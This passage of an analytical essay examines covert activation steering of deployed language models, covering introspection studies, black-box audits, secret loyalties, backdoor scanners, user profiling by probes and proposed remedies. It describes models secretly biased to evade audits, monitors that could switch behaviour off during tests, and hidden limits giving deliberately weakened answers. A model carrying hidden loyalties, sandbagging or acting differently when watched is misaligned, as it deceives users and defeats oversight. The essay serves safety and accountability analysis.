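This test made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the prompt told the model what to look for. A council officer reading a report on trams would have no reason to ask the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual. When Lindsey asked only that question, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

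Open models seem to be worse at noticing changes to their internal states. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations, attention heads and SAE features in eight models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007 over more than 11,000 paired trials, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in two of the models, a probe on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy. In the pain experiments, Qwen2.5-32B named the injected state in none of 2,880 steered trials, even though the same direction made it choose to delete the photographs.

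So the activations contain evidence of steering that the model's answers leave out. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for the point where this evidence is lost. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one turn of a conversation, removed the steering, and asked in the next turn whether anyone had injected a concept. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" around layer 60 of 64 that faded in the last two or three layers. The final probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without.

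When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect injections, those figures became 39.9% and 0.8%. But the same document made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation for the default denial. In Gemma 3 27B, some features promote the answer "no" unless features that respond to the injected vector suppress them. Training one small addition to the model raised its detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points.

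Developers could train models to report when they are being steered. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to do this. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts that it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. But in a detailed test of another model, detection worked only for steering vectors that pointed in similar directions to those used in training, and fell to around 1% for some other types.

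Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it either. Vectors meant to produce a particular wrong answer worked on Gemma 2 9B 14% of the time before the training and 40% afterwards, partly because the trained models still wrote fluent answers under steering strong enough to make the original models incoherent.

Even a reliable self-report would help only if it reached someone who could act on it. Such a report might expose an intruder who had tampered with a company's model, but a developer that steers its own model could prevent these reports, because it also controls how the model is trained and which answers reach users.

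### What outsiders can learn from a reference copy

An outsider with a trusted copy of a model can check whether a service is running the same model by comparing their answers. For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer from the service and several from the copy, and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) also needs only one answer per prompt from the service, and measures how unlikely the copy would be to produce that answer.

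An *API-TAIL* audit uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 tests where a different model had secretly written 10% of the answers, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution.

The method is designed to catch providers that substitute another model, but it might also detect steering that noticeably changed every answer. It would probably miss an edit that affected one request in a thousand, since 200 random requests would have only an 18% chance of including a steered answer. To find such an edit, the auditor would have to guess which subject triggers it, and perhaps use the targeted customer's account. A dishonest provider might also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model, according to the 2025 paper.

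Outsiders have no copy of a closed model, so *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests, with no false alarms in 16 controls. But this comparison can't reveal steering by the developer, because the official service would be steered too. An auditor can still compare answers across accounts or dates, or ask the model to compare two brands in both orders and check whether it always favours the same one.

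An auditor who finds a difference may still not know its cause. Camargo gives a short proof. Suppose a model's next word is "tram" with probability 0.6 and "bus" with probability 0.4, and the company wants 0.8 and 0.2. Adding log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 to the score for "tram" and log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 to the score for "bus" gives exactly those probabilities. A model trained to give 0.8 and 0.2 would produce the same answers, so the auditor can't tell from any number of answers which method the company used. A company accused of steering could blame a routine update, and its critics would need access to its systems to prove otherwise.

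A user who sees only one answer is unlikely to notice well-made steering, and the model is unlikely to report it. Outside testers have a good chance of detecting broad changes to open models, but a poor chance of detecting narrow changes to closed ones.

### What steering adds to a hidden prompt

A company that wants a report to leave out buses can already put an instruction in a prompt that the user never sees. The instruction takes effect at once and can apply to a single customer, so steering has no clear advantage in speed or in choosing whom to target. Prompting also requires no knowledge of features, and it beat most forms of steering on AxBench.

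Steering differs from a hidden prompt mainly in that it involves no text. Camargo points out that a hidden prompt can leak, or users may extract it, while an activation edit adds nothing to the prompt. A model might also mention a hidden instruction in its reasoning, or refuse to follow it. Any employee who found an instruction to play down maintenance costs would understand it, but they would have to run experiments to find out what a list of 4,096 numbers did.

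Like steering, changing the scores of individual words just before the model picks one leaves no text. An operator can do this, as in Camargo's proof, without knowing anything about features. But the method is crude. If the operator lowers the score for "bus", the model may write "coach" instead, whereas steering with a feature for buses could affect the concept in any wording.

For misuse, steering compares more favourably with fine-tuning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that fine-tuning can give a model a very selective bias that outside testers miss, though inspecting the training data can reveal it. A steering vector needs no training run, and an operator can remove it within minutes. Small sets of extra weights, once trained, offer much of the same flexibility.

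Changing a model's published rules is slower still. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* explains that a substantial rewrite of a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, requires legal and technical teams, company leaders and others to agree again. That delay is useful because any of these people could object, but someone using a hidden prompt or a steering vector can bypass them all.

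Read access to features may matter more for misuse than write access. A monitor can switch on a change in the model's behavior based on the meaning of a conversation, even if the user avoids the obvious words. Activations also differ between tests and real use, so a monitor could in principle switch the change off during an audit. A separate model reading the text could do some of this, but it would need much more compute.

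Only a weak version of the fourth claim is therefore true. Access to features can make secret influence harder to trace and easier to aim at particular subjects, but companies could already influence answers secretly without it. Banning only steering vectors would leave the older methods available.

### Who might abuse it

A developer has commercial reasons to misuse access to a model's features. Camargo describes "probability placement", in which a sponsor pays for an assistant to mention the sponsor's product more often, or to bring up its rivals' faults, in answers that aren't labelled as advertising. Camargo doesn't claim that any company does this. Models can also favour their makers by accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* mentions a case at xAI, which acknowledged the behaviour as unintended.

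The larger worry is concentration of power. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that a small group at Anthropic decided overnight which uses of a leading model were acceptable. The company also made it harder for others to catch up by withholding help with AI development. The essay asks whether the central problem is still aligning a model with its user, or is now aligning the company that controls it with humanity.

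*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* identifies company leaders and governments as the main concern. Senior staff can get round monitoring and have direct access to training systems. The most extreme outcome the essay considers is a coup. The essay covers loyalties trained into models, but many of the same people could probably also authorise changes to a running model.

The best reason to expect restraint is that exposure would harm the company. Anthropic abandoned its hidden limits the day after they became public. But critics could react that quickly only because Anthropic had published the policy, so the episode is weaker evidence about a company that publishes nothing.

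A government could press a developer to change its model's answers. Forethought compares this with governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Once a company has built the tools to alter answers selectively, it can no longer refuse by saying it lacks them.

Governments also test models, and they have good reason to look for bias towards a developer or a foreign state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has no such reason to look for bias in its own favour. AI companies also depend commercially on the executive branch, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them. The foundation adds that every institution able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch. OpenAI's arrangement with four private assessors is a partial exception.

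An insider or an intruder may have political or financial motives, or may work for a foreign state. They could do damage even if they couldn't retrain the model, because a steering vector of 4,096 numbers is only about 8 kilobytes. However, they would have to get the vector into the system that serves customers and keep it there. Colleagues might notice the change, and a routine update might remove it. Ordinary security measures should therefore work better against a lone insider than against a company's leaders.

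Open-weight models with their refusals removed circulate widely. Someone who uploads one could also have given it a backdoor, though users can at least search the open weights for it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce memorised training examples and looks for unusual patterns in its attention and outputs. The methods that Qin and colleagues tried failed in realistic settings, so finding no backdoor doesn't prove that a model is safe.

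The fifth claim is plausible for all these groups, though having a motive isn't evidence of abuse. Steering adds the most power for people who already run a closed model, and they are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Profiling users through monitors

Someone with only read access to a model's activations can't change its answers, but can still misuse what the activations reveal about users. A company could run probes on every conversation to guess traits that its customers never mentioned, such as their politics, age or health, and sell the guesses or act on them. The answers would stay the same, so comparing them with those of a reference copy of the model would not detect the probing.

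Many guesses about rare traits would be wrong, just as most flags can be false when dangers are rare. An insurer that bought a list of people flagged as ill might treat them all the same way, whether or not they were ill, and the people on it would have no way of knowing why.

Profiling is possible without access to features, because another language model could read the conversations, but probes take much less compute. A company that already monitors activations for dangerous requests would need little more than new labelled examples to monitor for political views as well. It could claim that all its monitoring was for safety, and outsiders couldn't easily check.

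Profiles become more dangerous when combined with steering. Camargo cites randomised experiments in which personalised conversations with a language model changed people's beliefs. Those conversations did not depend on steering, but a company could use a profile to decide which users get steered answers and how strong the steering is. A promise not to alter answers secretly would cover steering but not profiling, so rules on read access should also state what monitors may detect and who may see the results.

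### What the proposed remedies would catch

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices that developers use today: filtering training data, safety training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. It covers misuse by people outside governments, particularly for weapons and cyberattacks. Protecting users from a developer, or from someone who works for it, requires other measures.

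| Remedy | What it could catch | What it would miss | State today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against undisclosed interventions | Changes that an employee or auditor can show broke the promise | Changes nobody discovers, and companies that don't sign | Proposed |
| System spec | Prompts, filters or steering that contradict published rules | Rare violations that tests don't trigger | Model specs exist, but they may not cover the whole system |
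| Whistleblower protection | Abuse that several employees know about | A lone insider or intruder | Partial legal protection |
| Outside verification | Computation that differs from what the company declared | Small edits, or unfair rules that the company did declare | Early assessments and prototypes |
| Logs of interventions | Who made a change, when, and for which requests | Changes made outside the logging system | Proposed for independent review |
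| Limits on who may write to activations | A lone insider or an intruder with one stolen account | Company leaders who can approve a change | Closed weights keep the public out, but internal rules are rarely public |

Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that weaken or alter answers under certain conditions. It also wants disclosures to be prominent. Without that requirement, the original Fable policy might have complied, since it appeared in the system card. Forethought concedes that a pledge would give rather weak protection. But it would give employees a clear standard, and anyone who found a secret intervention could report it as a violation.

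A system spec would apply a company's published rules to its prompts, classifiers and steering as well as to the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought sees a plausible conflict between this rule and the hidden limits on Fable, and a system spec would have made that conflict clear.

Companies also need to show that they follow the rules. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* describes the current evidence as patchy and proposes regular reports that include results from after a model's release. Such reports would reveal frequent departures from the rules, but they would probably miss a model edit aimed at one council's accounts.

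An employee may be the only person who can explain a suspicious pattern that outsiders have found. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It might not protect one who revealed that a model's report was secretly slanted against buses. Whistleblower protection would also need to cover employees who report serious deception of users, and let them show the evidence to someone outside the company.

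Outside verification could reduce the need to rely on employees. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The client picks a block and recomputes it inside protected hardware, which could expose a steering vector added within that block. If a model had 12 blocks and the client checked one at random for each request, the client would have a 93% chance of checking the steered block at least once in 30 steered requests.

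*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to check, without protected hardware, how a provider produced an answer. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. It then produces a proof for each answer, based on random samples of the computation, that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. This would be a good way to catch a company that used a cheaper model or swapped its hidden prompt.

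The method would be much less reliable against steering. At the default setting, it guarantees detection only if wrong operations make up at least half of the total compute. A vector added at one of 48 layers would make at most about 2% wrong, because the later layers would correctly process the altered activation. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 6.6 times as many samples and still wouldn't cover such an edit. The prototype also needed 450 seconds of processing to prove one answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

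Even perfect verification would show only that the declared system produced the answer. If the company had included a biased hidden prompt in its commitment, the proof would still succeed. Camargo therefore also proposes independent review of the declared rules and signed records of every change to them.

Logs are useful only if the people under investigation can't edit them. A company could have the serving system record every intervention automatically and send a copy to an outside auditor. The log would need to include the reason for each change and the users affected, since it's hard to tell the purpose of a change from a list of numbers. Logs detailed enough to investigate abuse would contain sensitive information about users, so access to them also needs limits.

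Restricting write access would make abuse harder. A company could require two people from different teams to approve any change to a deployed model's activations. That would stop most insiders acting alone, but not abuse ordered by the company's leaders. Approval rules, logs and legal protection work best together, because logs preserve evidence of abuse that the rules don't prevent, and legal protection helps employees take that evidence to outsiders.

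### Whether disclosure would weaken safeguards

A company may object that full disclosure would help people get around its real safeguards. The objection has some merit, because visible blocks give attackers feedback, and publishing the monitor's direction and threshold would help them even more.

A company can tell the public which subjects a safeguard limits, what kind of intervention it uses and how users can appeal, and give the technical details only to auditors. This would let outsiders judge the policy without showing attackers exactly how to evade it.

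Notices on individual requests are harder to reconcile with secrecy, and delaying them would help only a little. In the earlier example, where one of 16 phrases triggered a limit, an attacker could send four carefully chosen combinations of the phrases at once and identify the trigger when the notices arrived. A company that gives notices therefore has to build stronger classifiers or accept more false positives, as Anthropic found with Fable.

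This drawback may justify some secrecy about how a safeguard detects dangerous requests. It is a weaker reason to give users deliberately poor answers that look like the model's best work, because the company can refuse openly instead. It doesn't apply to a council that asks for a fair comparison of trams and buses, since the council isn't trying to get round a safeguard.
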